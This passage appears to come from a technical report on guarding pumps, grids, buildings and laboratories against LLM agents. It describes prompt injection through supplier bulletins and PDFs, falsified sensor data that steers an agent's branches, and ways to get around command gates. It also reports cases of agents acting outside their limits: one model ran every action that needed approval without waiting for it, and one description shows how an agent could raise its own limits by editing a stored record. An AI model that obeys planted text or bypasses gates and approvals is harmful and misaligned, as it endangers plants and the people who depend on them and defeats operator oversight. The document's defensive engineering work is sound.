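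This could separate the two identical 80% commands, because one value came from the operator's request and the other from a contractor's note.

In its headline result, Agent-Sentry blocked 94.3% of successful attacks and allowed 95.1% of harmless runs on the same AgentDojo and AgentDyn traces used to fit its rules. On traces held back from the fitting, it blocked 93.2% and allowed 87.1%, so it stopped about one harmless run in eight.

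In the same comparison, CaMeL blocked 99.3% of attacks with a utility score of 31.0%. The two systems' utility scores are not strictly comparable, because Agent-Sentry judged recordings of runs that had already succeeded, while CaMeL had to complete the tasks itself. CaMeL took 26.6 seconds per run, compared with about 5 seconds for Agent-Sentry's rule-based version.

A plant repeats the same operations daily, which should make normal behaviour easier to learn. Rare emergencies are harder, because the correct response to a burst pipe, for example, may look unlike anything in the records. The rule-based version also needs examples of attacks, which a plant is unlikely to have, and it allows any action that matches none of its rules. A utility would want pump commands that match no rule to be blocked by default.

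Agent-Sentry also depends on the agent to report where its values came from, even though that agent may have been manipulated. Sequeira and colleagues added checks that compare those reports with the source text, but they acknowledge that the system still relies on the agent's reports.

### A reader and an actor at the pumping station

A simpler design, based on the map-reduce and dual-model patterns, can give the utility much of the same protection. One model reads each supplier's bulletin and fills in a form. A separate program or agent, the actor, uses the form to adjust the pump and never sees the bulletin.

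| Field | Permitted entries |
|---|---|
| Pump model | One of the three models the utility owns |
| Kind of notice | Speed limit, inspection, part replacement or other |
| Maximum speed | A whole number from 40% to 100%, or none |
| Urgency | Routine, this week or today |

The process has five steps:

1. Software opens a new session for each bulletin and gives the text to the reader, which has no tools and no memory of other bulletins.
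2. The reader fills in the four fields.
3. Ordinary software, not a model, checks every entry against the permitted list and rejects the whole form if one does not fit.
4. The actor receives the accepted form, the tank level and the present pump speed. It may lower the speed to respect the limit.
5. If the software rejects the form, or the reader chose "other", the original bulletin goes to a member of staff.

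Suppose a bulletin contains a planted instruction to stop the pump and raise the alarm threshold. Even if the reader accepts the instruction, it has no tool for doing either, and the form has no field for passing the instruction on. The reader can only fill in the four fields wrongly.

The form allows 3 × 4 × 62 × 3 = 2,232 combinations, so engineers could test the actor's response to each one at several tank levels before connecting the actor to the pump. They could not test every possible bulletin this way. With a form this simple, the actor may not need to be a language model.

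Small conveniences can undo the separation. A "remarks" field would pass free text straight to the actor, as would an error message that quotes a rejected entry or a search tool that lets the actor look up the original bulletin when the form seems unclear.

The form loses detail. If the supplier recommends a lower speed only when the water is near freezing, the form has no field for that condition. The reader might choose "other", or leave the condition out and apply the limit all year. The utility would have to add a field, and keep revising the form as suppliers write about new problems.

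### When a permitted field contains a false number

Suppose someone changes the maximum speed in the bulletin from 90% to 40%. The text contains no instruction to the assistant. The reader copies the number correctly, the software accepts it because it is in the permitted range, and the actor slows the pump as designed.

Running the pump at 40% speed could be as bad as stopping it. The pressure from a typical centrifugal pump varies with the square of its speed, so at 40% speed it produces about 16% of full pressure. If that is too little to lift water to the tank, the tank in the earlier example would be empty in ten hours.

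CaMeL has the same gap. If its program raises the pump speed whenever the tank is low, a false level reading will trigger that step without changing the plan. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering, because the attacker chooses among branches the planner has already written. Tracking does not solve this either, because a false reading from a sensor the utility labels as trusted gets the same label as a true one. Sequeira and colleagues exclude tampering with data on its way to the agent, and concede that Agent-Sentry may pass a convincing fake invoice that contains the attacker's account number.

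One response is to decide in advance which facts an outsider may supply. In *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026), the planner asks the user for any security-critical value that no authorised source can establish. For the pump, an operator could phone the supplier to confirm each new speed limit before the actor uses it. That would work for bulletins, which arrive occasionally, but not for a tank level that changes all day.

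The utility could also require two sources, so that the actor slows the pump only if a bulletin warns of bearing failures and a contractor has reported vibration. A forged bulletin alone would then not be enough, although a dishonest contractor could wait for a genuine warning and add a false report. A limit based on the pump's own behaviour would not depend on either document. It could block a speed of 40% as too slow to fill the tank, whoever had suggested it.

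## Checking each command before it reaches equipment

A command gate releases or refuses each command the agent proposes, and it would block a pump speed of 40%. The gate is ordinary code with fixed rules, so planted text cannot change its decision.

The gate tests what a command would do, not why the agent proposed it. The owner should therefore set the limits so that the plant can tolerate the worst command they allow.

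### A closed list of commands

*Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* formally defines a command gate as a finite list of actions, rules for the settings each action can take, and a fixed function that returns "allow" or "deny". If the function is correct and every action has to pass through it, nothing the model writes can cause an action that is missing from the list or that the function denies.

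For the pumping station, the list could contain a single command that sets the speed of a named pump to a whole-number percentage. Stopping a pump, changing an alarm threshold and loading a PLC program are not on the list, so the gate rejects them. It also rejects any command that sets a speed of 800% or names a pump that doesn't exist.

A closed list is safer than a list of exclusions because it blocks any new tool from the supplier until somebody adds that tool to the list. To make the WinCC OA server read-only, for example, an engineer has to exclude 19 tools, and any tool the supplier added later would get through until somebody noticed it.

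### Range and rate limits for the pump

The range should come from what the pump does to the tank. In the earlier example, the pump at full speed delivers 90 cubic metres an hour, of which customers use 40 and the tank gains 50. Assume also that the tank is 18 metres above the pump, and that the pump at full speed could push water up 50 metres before the flow stopped. Pressure varies with the square of the speed, and losses in the pump and pipe with the square of the flow. At a fraction *s* of full speed, the flow in cubic metres an hour is then

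90 × √((50*s*² − 18) ÷ 32).

| Speed | Flow (m³ an hour) | Change in the tank (m³ an hour) | Result, starting from 400 of 500 m³ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0 | −40 | Empty in 10 hours |
| 70% | 41 | +1 | Almost steady |
| 80% | 60 | +20 | Overflows in 5 hours |
| 88% | 72 | +32 | Overflows in 3 hours |
| 100% | 90 | +50 | Overflows in 2 hours |

A minimum of 70% keeps the tank from draining at this level of demand. The maximum depends on how long staff need to respond. If the utility wants three hours between a wrong command and an overflow, the maximum is 88%. These figures are assumptions, and a real utility would use its own pump's measured curve.

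A limit on the rate of change protects the pipes from pressure surges and gives staff time to notice a drift. Limiting the size of each step is not enough, because an agent can take many small steps. On the live air-handling plant, Joo and Kim combined a maximum step size with hourly and cumulative limits and a waiting time between changes.

The pump's rule might allow changes of up to 5 percentage points, at least 15 minutes apart, with a total of no more than 10 points in any hour. Raising the speed from 70% to 88% then takes 75 minutes, which delays the overflow by about half an hour. Without the hourly limit, the agent could change the speed by 20 points an hour. The rule applies only to the agent, so an operator at the SCADA screen can still make a large change in an emergency.

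### Conditions on the state of the plant

A fixed range still allows commands that are safe only some of the time. At 88%, the tank overflows in three hours if it starts with 400 cubic metres, but in under 40 minutes if it starts with 480.

In *The Limit Is in the Input, Not the Model*, Taukoor, Wang and Shankararaman (2026) built 15 pairs of test cases. Each pair combines one command with two machine states, only one of which makes the command safe. For example, opening an inlet valve is safe when a tank is 50% full but not when it is 96% full. A checker that receives only the command has the same input both times, so it can't distinguish the two cases even if it has the safety rules. If it gives the same answer to both, it must be wrong once, and if it answers at random, it will be right once on average.

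Tests on four open models with 7 to 24 billion parameters confirmed this. Without the machine's state, none could reliably tell the paired cases apart, even with the rules in the prompt. When the researchers added the state, the models judged 13, 11, 4 and 0 of the 15 pairs correctly. A simple program that applied the rules got all 15 right, but this was inevitable because the same rules defined the correct answers.

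The study also shows how an accuracy figure can mislead a buyer. Given only the commands, one model refused them all and scored 66%, while another allowed them all and scored 34%. The scores differed only because about two-thirds of the test cases were unsafe. A buyer should ask what share of unsafe commands a gate stops and what share of safe ones it releases.

Fixed checks also did better than a language model acting as judge in part of a larger simulation. *OperAItor* (Vyas and Mercangöz, 2026) tested agents on 20 combinations of faults in a simulated chemical plant. With the smallest model, Llama 3.2 3B, the plant had to stop in 13 of the 20 scenarios when nothing checked the agent's actions. Fixed checks reduced this to 7, but the language-model judge raised it to 15. With the other three models and some form of checking, the plant stopped in 5 to 8 scenarios. The scenarios involved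 faults, not attacks, so they measure protection against an agent's mistakes.

For the pumping station, the gate might require that:

- the level reading is less than five minutes old;
- no tank alarm is active;
- no operator has changed the speed in the past two hours;
- the tank holds less than 450 cubic metres, if the command would raise the speed.

All of these conditions must hold. *ADMITBench* (2026), a framework for evaluating models' advice to industrial operators, follows the same principle that good results on other checks cannot make up for one hard failure. The gate must also get the level from the control system, not from the agent, because an agent that has accepted a false level would pass it on.

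### Predicting the result

The 450-cubic-metre threshold is crude because the right speed also depends on demand. The gate can instead predict the level two hours ahead by adding two hours of net flow to the present level. If it requires a result between 100 and 480 cubic metres, it reaches these decisions:

| Present level | Customers' use an hour | Proposed speed | Predicted level | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
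| 400 m³ | 40 m³ | 88% | 465 m³ | Release |
| 440 m³ | 40 m³ | 88% | 505 m³ | Refuse |
| 440 m³ | 40 m³ | 80% | 479 m³ | Release |
| 400 m³ | 10 m³ | 80% | 499 m³ | Refuse |

*Neuro-Agentic Control* (2026) describes a similar straight-line forecast for a tank and lists effects that the forecast misses, including interactions with the inflow, pressure surges and sensor delay. The pump therefore still needs its rate limit, because the prediction would not show a surge that bursts a pipe.

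More elaborate simulations, called digital twins, follow the plant's live state and can also refuse when their predictions are too uncertain. *Explainable Wastewater Digital Twins* (Simethy, Ortiz Arroyo and Durdevic, 2026) describes one for wastewater treatment that can abstain when it cannot statistically certify a proposed aeration or dosing setpoint.

A gate can also do harm by rejecting a command. Suppose an operator has left the pump at 100% and the tank holds 470 cubic metres. The assistant proposes 95%, the largest reduction the rate limit allows. The predicted level is still far above 480 cubic metres, so the gate rejects the command and the pump stays at 100%. Either the rules need an exception for commands that move an unsafe plant towards safety, or the gate must hand control to the ordinary PLC loop.

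### Why only the gate should hold the credentials

A gate protects the pump only if the agent has no other way to reach it. An agent can bypass the gate if it has a login to the PLC or can run programs on a computer that stores one. Only the operators and the gate should have credentials that allow changes to the pump, and the agent should have credentials only for the gate.

Many PLCs don't require credentials. For those PLCs, the firewall must instead allow write commands only from the gate and the operators' SCADA server. The agent must also be unable to edit the gate's rules.

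Mylonas, Foti and Varvarigos (2026), in *A Governance-Aware Large Language Model Orchestrated Agentic Digital Twin*, measured what happens without such a layer. Their assistant answers questions for control-room staff by running analyses on a simulated copy of the Greek transmission grid. Software outside the model enforces four rules:

1. Only tools on a fixed list can run.
2. No request can exceed a set number of steps.
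3. A tool with side effects needs an operator's approval.
4. Every number the operator receives comes from the analysis software, not from the model.

The rules held in all 1,416 runs with four models, including runs with planted instructions and corrupted data. When the researchers removed the layer, one of the models carried out every action that needed approval without waiting for it, in all 45 runs that included such an action. The layer added only 12 to 16 milliseconds per request.

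An operator's approval is a single-use token tied to one user, one tool and one exact group of settings, so an agent cannot get approval for a harmless action and use it for another. The token expires after five minutes by default.

Disabling the controls one at a time showed that they block different kinds of requests. Without format checks, 18 of 36 malformed requests got through. Without the list of allowed tools, all nine attempts to use an unlisted tool passed the point where the layer should have stopped them. The actions that needed approval were simulations and forecasts, so the study provides evidence that software can enforce these rules but doesn't test the control of real equipment. The layer also doesn't ensure that the model chooses correctly. In the main tests, the model chose the wrong tool or settings in 11 of 310 ordinary tasks.

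### TwinGridShield and the accuracy of its model

*TwinGridShield* (Rafy, August 2026) describes a gate that simulates each command to a power grid before releasing it. The test grid is a standard model with 14 connection points, five generators and 20 lines. An agent can ask to change a generator's output, open a line or cut part of the demand.

If *x* is the grid's present state, *a* the proposed command and *f* the simulation, the gate releases *a* only when

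*a* is well formed and *f*(*x*, *a*) is in *S*.

The safe set *S* contains the states in which the grid stays connected, no line or generator exceeds its limit, and cuts to demand stay within a budget. If the gate refuses a command, it leaves the grid unchanged and sends an operator or a separately certified controller a list of the limits the command would have broken.

Rafy compared this rule with simpler ones in 500 trials that represented an agent under attack.

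| Check before release | Unsafe commands released |
|---|---|
| None | 421 |
| Format only | 421 |
| Filter for suspicious text | 210 |
| TwinGridShield | 0 |

Format checks made no difference because every unsafe command was well formed. In another 500 trials without an attack, TwinGridShield also stopped 40 unsafe commands that represented ordinary mistakes, and it blocked no safe ones.

A random source, rather than a language model, proposed the commands. Rafy configured it to choose an unsafe one 84% of the time under attack, so the 421 is not evidence of how often agents would choose unsafe commands. The zero is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the same simulation determined which commands counted as unsafe and which ones the gate released. The result confirms that the program follows its own rule.

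Rafy's tests with an inaccurate model are more informative. They measured the share of truly unsafe commands that the gate accepted.

| Size of the error | Load readings wrong in either direction | Real line ratings below those modelled |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% |
| 5% | 1.94% | 10.24% |
| 10% | 4.02% | 16.85% |
| 20% | 5.63% | 30.09% |

The percentage in the load column is the largest error at any point. These errors were random, so they partly cancelled out, but the errors in the ratings all made the grid look safer than it was. The pumping station would have the same problem if its drawings gave the tank's capacity as 500 cubic metres but the tank held only 450. Every prediction would then overestimate the remaining space.

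Wider safety margins would reduce these errors but block more safe commands. Rafy tested only single commands, so the results don't cover commands that are each acceptable but together lead to an unsafe state.

### When the agent and the gate share false readings

The errors in Rafy's load readings were random, whereas an attacker would choose them. *Agreement Is Not Assurance* (Xia, 2026) studies this harder case on a simulated local grid with 26 solar installations. The agent considers requests to let some of them export more power, which is safe as long as the voltage stays below a limit. Both the agent and the gate estimate the voltage partly from data that the solar equipment reports. If an attacker falsifies that data, the agent may propose an unsafe increase and the gate may approve it, because both rely on the same false estimate.

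Xia's alternative gate also takes readings from four customer meters that report through a separate channel. It adds the predicted voltage rise to each reading and compares the total with the limit. It can then apply part of the request and check whether the voltage changes as predicted.

| Gate | Unsafe requests approved under attack | Safe requests rejected without an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, with a test for bad data | 95% | 3% |
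| Ordinary, with a 0.5% safety margin | 71% | 51% |
| Ordinary, with a 1% safety margin | 22% | 100% |
| Independent meters | 3.1% | 22% |

All the safe requests in this test were within 1% of the limit. The meter check rejected almost no safe requests further from the limit, so in everyday operation it would reject far fewer than 22% of safe requests.

The gate should test the safety claim directly against evidence that it chooses itself and that an attacker on the main data channel cannot alter. When the gate asked the compromised source for fresh readings, it still approved 94% of unsafe requests. How the gate uses the independent readings also matters. Xia gave two gates the same target rate of false rejections and the same four meter readings. The gate that compared the readings directly with the limit approved 8% of unsafe requests. The other approved 32% because it blended the readings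 into its general estimate, where the false data outweighed them.

The new gate still relied on data from the solar equipment to predict how much the voltage would rise, and attacks designed for this gate got 87% of unsafe requests through. Xia changed the prediction to use the operator's own settings. Attacks designed for the revised gate then succeeded 20% of the time, compared with 11% for an attack designed for the ordinary gate on the same new cases. The 3.1% figure comes from the original cases, so 20% is the better estimate for an attacker who knows how the gate works.

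Errors in the grid's records can also cause the gate to approve unsafe requests. When the records placed a solar unit on the wrong electrical phase, the ordinary gate approved 42% of unsafe requests and the improved one approved 12%. The errors made meter readings less reliable as a check, because the gate used the same wrong records to interpret them.

The pumping station could apply the rule by using a second tank-level sensor of a different type, on its own cable. The gate would use the higher reading to check whether the tank might overflow and the lower one to check whether it might run empty. If the main sensor reported 400 cubic metres and the second 440, the gate would refuse 88%. This protection is lost if both readings travel over the same radio link, or if a technician calibrated both sensors from the same wrong drawing.

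### Whether agents check for themselves

Xia also tested whether capable agents need an external gate. In November 2026, Claude Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 handled requests on the same grid and had tools to read the independent meters. Without a gate, they checked the meters in 89% to 100% of sessions. When the attack used only false data, none of their decisions on 174 unsafe requests caused a violation.

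A planted note that discouraged checking made two of the models less reliable. Each model received 29 unsafe requests along with the note. Haiku approved two without reading a meter, Sonnet approved one after reading meters in the wrong places, and Opus approved none. Errors in the grid's records led to four violations by Haiku and one by Sonnet, out of 23 unsafe requests each. Xia applied the gate to all the decisions made without it, which removed seven violations and added none.

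In a further trial, Haiku and Sonnet could call the gate as an optional tool. Haiku used it in 93% of sessions and Sonnet in all of them. Making it compulsory did not reduce violations, because the gate had wrongly approved almost all of the remaining ones. A simple script that never called the gate caused 72 violations when the check was voluntary and none when it was compulsory, but in the compulsory case it also released no power.

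A compulsory gate therefore adds little while an agent is careful, but it still works after a model upgrade or a planted note makes the agent less careful. Requiring the gate reduced the amount of power the agents safely released by 2 to 5 percentage points. The trials covered one family of models, and the attackers did not adapt to the agents' checks.

### Gates in laboratories

A laboratory command can be dangerous because of its timing even when the final quantities are correct. *Safe-SDL* (2026) describes a safety framework for automated laboratories that handles each physical operation as a transaction:

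1. The agent submits a request.
2. The system reserves the equipment and records its present state.
3. A digital twin simulates the whole operation, including the steps between the start and the end.
4. Fixed checks compare the simulation with the laboratory's limits.
5. The equipment carries out the operation, and software stops it if the readings depart too far from the prediction.
6. Sensors confirm the result, and the system releases the equipment.

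In the paper's example, an agent proposes adding all of a catalyst at once. The simulation predicts a temperature spike of 300°C, more than the reactor's cooling can handle, so the system refuses. The agent then proposes adding it drop by drop over 30 minutes, and the system allows it. A check on the total amount alone would have allowed both proposals.

The framework also includes a control barrier function, a method that corrects a command instead of refusing it. Let *h* be the distance from a limit. The controller requires

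d*h*/d*t* ≥ −γ*h*,

so the distance can shrink only in proportion to what remains, and the method chooses the permitted command closest to the original. For the pumping station, *h* is 480 minus the tank's level. With γ at 0.25 per hour and a level of 400, the tank may gain at most 0.25 × 80 = 20 cubic metres an hour, so a request for 88% becomes about 80%. At a level of 440, it becomes just under 75%. This suits a pump better than an experiment, where a silently altered command could spoil the result.

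*Safe-SDL* supports its design with examples and other groups' systems rather than attack trials. *APEXA* (2026) reports a narrower test at a synchrotron, a large X-ray research facility. Its server checks each motor command against the limit switches and permitted positions, and checks the move's size, speed and duration. None of 200 test commands got past these checks with any of four models, but the motors were simulated.

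Limits on a machine may also fail to cover the process inside it. *Agent-authored deposition recipes for X-ray multilayer mirrors* (2026) describes an agent that operates a real coating machine through control software that enforces fixed limits. The software has no model of the coating process. Several process rules, including how quickly the power can rise, are project policy and are not built into the machine. Nobody has tested these protections against deliberate attacks.

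*Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (Liu, Isbrandt and colleagues, 2026), from the University of Toronto, gives the most detailed account of an agent using a real instrument. The agent chose which chemical samples an analyser should measure. Before it could start, a researcher approved the objective, samples, method, volume per injection and maximum number of injections. The agent could then work within those limits without asking again, and it once worked for almost eight and a half hours without a message from the researcher.

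Software on two computers checked each request before it reached the analyser. Of the agent's 465 tool calls, these checks refused or deferred 12.

| Reason | Requests |
|---|---|
| The agent repeated an identical request | 3 |
| The sample was already in the queue | 3 |
| The measurement campaign already existed | 2 |
| Another session was using the analyser | 2 |
| The researcher had not yet enabled the agent | 1 |
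| The queue was full | 1 |

None of these was an attack. The checks control access to the analyser but do not assess whether an experiment is chemically dangerous, so a laboratory that lets an agent mix reagents would need further checks.

The trial also revealed a way around the approval step. About 20 minutes after approving the campaign, the researcher raised the limit from 20 to 30 injections so that every sample could be measured. The interface had no way to amend an approved campaign, so the change went directly into the database record. This change was legitimate, but it shows that a gate's limits are only as secure as the record that stores them. If an agent at the pumping station could edit that record, it could raise its own maximum speed.

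### A gate for a building

Joo and Kim's air-handling trial is an example of how to check commands in a building. Their software first checks that the tag is on the list for the current run and that the value is in range. It then checks whether a person has recently changed something, so that the agent does not immediately undo an operator's decision. Last, it checks the command against the limits on change. If the command passes, the software writes the value, reads it back and records the result. It also records the commands it refuses. Reading the value back is useful in a building because a command with higher priority may have overridden the agent's.

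For an office building with laboratories, the rules might look like this. The figures are only examples.

| Command | Range | Maximum change | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office temperature setpoint | 19 to 25°C | 1°C an hour | No occupant has changed it in the past two hours |
| Fresh-air damper | 15% to 60% open | 10 points every 10 minutes | In freezing weather, hot water is flowing through the heating coil |
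| Supply fan speed | 40% to 90% | 5 points every 5 minutes | No fire alarm is active, and duct pressure is normal |
| Laboratory exhaust fan speed | Not on the list | None | None |

The condition on the damper prevents a burst coil, the risk that placed the damper among the more dangerous values in the earlier ranking. The damper's minimum opening keeps fresh air coming in. The gate should measure the water flow with a sensor on the coil, because a pump's "on" signal doesn't show that water is moving.

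Neubauer and colleagues also want fixed safety limits outside the language model and an operator override that works when the model is unavailable. Even with those protections, they favour an advisory role for the model, so an owner who lets it control equipment should start with the office temperature, the least harmful value in the earlier ranking. The model should not control the exhaust fan, because a safe speed depends on what people are doing under the fume hoods, which the building's sensors may not measure.

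## Human approval and independent safety systems

Any gate will pass some wrong commands, such as an ordinary pump speed that the assistant proposed because of a forged work order. The utility can therefore require an operator to approve each change before the gate releases it. It can also install equipment that stops the pump when the tank is nearly full, regardless of who approved the command.

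### When approval is a real check

An operator's approval protects the plant only if the operator would notice a bad request and refuse it, and has enough time to do so. In *Why is alarm management an issue?*, Britain's Health and Safety Executive similarly asks that operators have time to respond to alarms before the plant's condition escalates. A tank that takes two hours to overflow allows enough time, but a heater that can ignite solvent within minutes may not.

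The operator also needs information that did not come from the assistant, such as the tank level on the SCADA screen. A contractor's note attached to the request does not help the operator check it if the same note misled the assistant.

Approval requests have to be few enough for the operator to examine each one, and the operator has to be free to refuse. Managers can undermine that freedom by asking operators to justify every refusal but no approvals. Operators are freer to refuse if engineers leave the pump under its ordinary PLC control loop after a refusal, so that refusing does no harm.

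### Approval fatigue

Most of the evidence on approving agents' actions comes from programming. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes approval fatigue as people no longer paying close attention to what they approve. Claude Code, the company's programming agent, used to ask permission by default before running commands. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approved 97% of these requests. Most of the commands were probably harmless, so that figure alone is weak evidence of approval fatigue. But when the agent presented whole plans for approval, users rejected 39% of them.

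Anthropic also commissioned an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automatic classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

Anthropic used these results to justify making the classifier the default, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers had little to lose because they were not working on their own projects, so an operator responsible for a town's water would probably take more care. Testers who reached 50 requests may also have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start. Even so, 13.6% is very low for commands chosen to look dangerous.

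Willison, a software developer who writes about prompt injection, points out that the classifier still let through 11% of the dangerous commands. Anthropic itself recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of real-world incidents with agents and files, and finds that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105. In 80 reports, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the approval request showed a command but not what it would do to the files. People file such reports when something goes wrong, so the numbers do not show how often approval works.

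### The standing approval in the mock SCADA test

In the July 2025 test in which a PDF led Claude to switch on a simulated pump, the engineer had earlier clicked "always accept" for writing to tags, so later writes no longer needed approval. veganmosfet attributes that click to fatigue with the approval requests.

veganmosfet recommends explicit confirmation for every action. This would have helped if the engineer had read the request, but it would also bring back the stream of requests that led to the click. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes the same trade-off: standing approvals reduce fatigue but silently widen what the agent can do unchecked.

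A narrower standing approval is a possible compromise. *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) reports a trial with 16 people, of whom 13 said they used "Always Allow" simply to dismiss requests and only 3 said they read requests carefully. In the system tested, "Always Allow" applied only within a specific boundary, such as a particular resource, instead of to everything a tool could do. Fifteen of the 16 preferred this system. The sample is small, and a preference does not show that the system stops attacks, but narrower approval limits the damage from a careless click.

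At the pumping station, a standing approval might cover speed reductions of up to 5 percentage points while the tank holds between 300 and 450 cubic metres, and expire at the end of the shift. The Toronto researcher set a similar limit by approving a fixed number of injections. The gate should store and enforce the approval, because if the desktop assistant does this instead, an engineer can switch the check off with one click.

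### What the operator should see

Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, tested how the content of a request affects the decision to approve it. Eighty volunteers each judged 12 requests from an office agent, half of them harmful. In one harmful request, the agent asked to send an approved auditor a file it had built from data the user had told it not to share.

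| What the reviewer saw | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact command as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| The user's original instructions and a log of events as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged to show the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

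Better information more than halved the share of harmful requests that reviewers approved. Rearranging the facts had a less certain benefit, lowering harmful approvals by 7.9 percentage points after adjustment, with a 95% interval from a fall of 19.7 points to a rise of 3.8. It made no difference when the harm depended on several linked steps, and reviewers approved 7 of 30 such requests with either display.

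These figures may overstate how well human review works. Half the requests in the study were harmful. In practice, an operator might see hundreds of harmless requests before a harmful one, and would probably be less alert by then.

The pump request "set speed to 88%" corresponds to the first or second row of the table. A more useful request would also show the current tank level, the predicted level in two hours, the operator's last change, and that the reason for the request came from a contractor's work order. Software outside the model should assemble this information, because a misled assistant may misdescribe its own request. Hossain and colleagues built their display from a separate record of what the agent had done.

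### Automation bias

An operator with time and good information may still defer to the assistant because of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on automated output and discount information that contradicts it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites an experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed an AI system's suggested labels. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when this took extra effort, or when they had a favourable view of AI. An approval screen that requires one click to approve an action but a form to reject it would encourage the same mistake.

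Automation bias may have contributed to the 2010 rupture of an Enbridge pipeline, which spilled crude oil into the Kalamazoo River in Michigan. *Federated Fog Computing for Remote Industry 4.0 Applications* (2023) names it as a major factor, but this account is second-hand, and a single accident cannot show how common the bias is in control rooms.

There is also evidence that trained staff are less prone to automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found the bias in nine studies and not in four others. Many of the nine used paid online workers with no stake in the task. The bias was much weaker or absent where experts did realistic work. An experienced pump operator is closer to those experts than to an online worker.

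A control-room experiment could measure how often operators follow plausible but wrong AI suggestions. *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (2024) describes a suitable setup, in which two groups run a simulated formaldehyde plant and only one gets AI suggestions. Researchers could adapt it by making some of those suggestions wrong.

### How many requests an operator can judge

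Plants have long experience of alarm systems that interrupt operators too often. The main references are EEMUA 191, a British guide, and ISA-18.2, an American standard. IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021) summarises their limits on alarm rates. In steady operation, an operator should get about one alarm every ten minutes on average. About two in ten minutes is less than ideal, and more than two is poor. In a disturbance, the maximum is ten alarms in ten minutes.

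The steady limit of one alarm every ten minutes, or 144 a day, is based on an estimate that an operator takes ten minutes to assess an alarm, act, and see the process start to recover. Chemical Engineering, a trade magazine, reports that thousands of alarms a day are common. Human Factors 101's *Alarm management* describes an extreme case from Esso, where investigators counted 8,500 alarms in one 12-hour shift, almost 120 times the limit.

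Approval requests and alarms compete for an operator's attention. If each request or alarm takes ten minutes, an operator can handle six an hour. Suppose the utility's operator already gets three alarms an hour, which leaves time for three requests. If assistants at 20 stations each asked for one speed change an hour, the operator would get 23 items an hour, almost four times the limit. To stay within the limit, each station could make a request only about once every seven hours.

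Ten minutes may be too high an estimate for one approval. The volunteers in the office study took less than 40 seconds, though they only had to read a screen. If checking a pump request took two minutes, the operator in this example could judge 15 an hour and do nothing else. A reasonable starting estimate is therefore 3 to 15 requests an hour, and the utility should time its own operators on realistic requests.

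The gate can enforce the quota. It should also treat an unanswered request as a refusal, reject identical repeats, and stop forwarding routine requests during an alarm flood. Under the IChemE Safety Centre's guidance, a flood begins when there are more than ten alarms in ten minutes and ends when that rate falls below five.

### Human intervention and fast processes

The December 2025 guidance from CISA and ASD's ACSC gives different advice for AI that makes recommendations and AI that controls equipment. A plant can review recommendations under its existing change-approval procedure. When AI is changing control logic, the agencies suggest using safety thresholds, other sensors or changes in the plant's state to trigger human intervention. At the pumping station, for example, the gate could suspend the assistant's write access when the tank reaches 450 cubic metres, until an operator restores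 it.

The agencies also want operators to know how often a system raises false alarms compared with how often real problems occur. Suppose that one request in 1,000 is harmful, and that a warning light flags 90% of harmful requests and 5% of harmless ones. Out of 100,000 requests, it would flag 90 harmful and 4,995 harmless ones. Fewer than 2% of its warnings would be real, so an operator would soon learn to ignore them.

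Operators have more time to intervene before a command runs than after. If the gate holds an optional speed change for approval, a slow answer means losing only the benefit of the change. Once the pump is running too fast, the operator has to act before the tank overflows. Two hours may be enough time, but a pressure surge happens too fast for any operator to interrupt.

For this reason, the agencies call for failsafe mechanisms that return an AI-enabled process to ordinary automation or manual control. Where this changeover would take too long, the plant needs protection that acts without human intervention.

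### Protection that acts by itself

Plants, buildings and laboratories already use several kinds of independent protection.

| Protection | How it acts | Whether a network intruder could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Relief valve | Pressure pushes the valve open against a spring | No, although corrosion or a blockage could |
| Hardwired trip | A float switch or thermostat cuts power through a relay | No, if no programmable device can override the relay |
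| Safety instrumented system | Separate sensors and logic shut a valve or stop a machine | Possibly, as the Triton attack showed |
| Building fire system | Detectors signal a separate panel, which stops fans and closes smoke dampers | Possibly, if the panel accepts commands from the building's network |
| Laboratory interlock | A door switch or airflow sensor cuts power to dangerous equipment | Not if it is hardwired, but possibly if software makes the decision |

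ISA (2016), which gives guidance on reviewing plants for vulnerability to cyberattack, treats control loops, safety instrumented functions and operators' responses to alarms as generally hackable, but not mechanical devices such as relief valves. It includes operators' responses because an attacker can falsify what operators see. An operator who checks only the main tank sensor before approving an action can be deceived in the same way.

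Marszal's *Security PHA review for analyzing process plant vulnerability to cyberattack* gives further examples of safeguards an intruder cannot reach over a network. One is piping that can withstand more pressure than the pump can produce. Another is a relay that disconnects a motor when its current is too high or too low. A plant can also copy a computer-based safety function in analogue electronics, which have no program for an attacker to change.

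At the pumping station, a float switch near the top of the tank could cut the motor's power. This would prevent an overflow but would not keep the tank from running empty, because the switch can only stop the pump. Designers have to decide which state is safe for each process. Stopping a laboratory's exhaust fan, for example, could expose people to toxic vapour.

### Probability of failure on demand

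A high-level trip may do nothing for years, and a fault in it may go unnoticed until the tank is nearly full. Engineers therefore rate it by its probability of failure on demand (PFD), the chance that it fails when needed. The international standard IEC 61508 uses this measure for electronic safety systems in all industries, and IEC 61511 applies the same approach to process plants such as refineries.

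The standards define four safety integrity levels. For a function that acts only occasionally, level 1 means a probability of failure on demand (PFD) between 1 in 10 and 1 in 100. Each higher level lowers both limits by a factor of ten.

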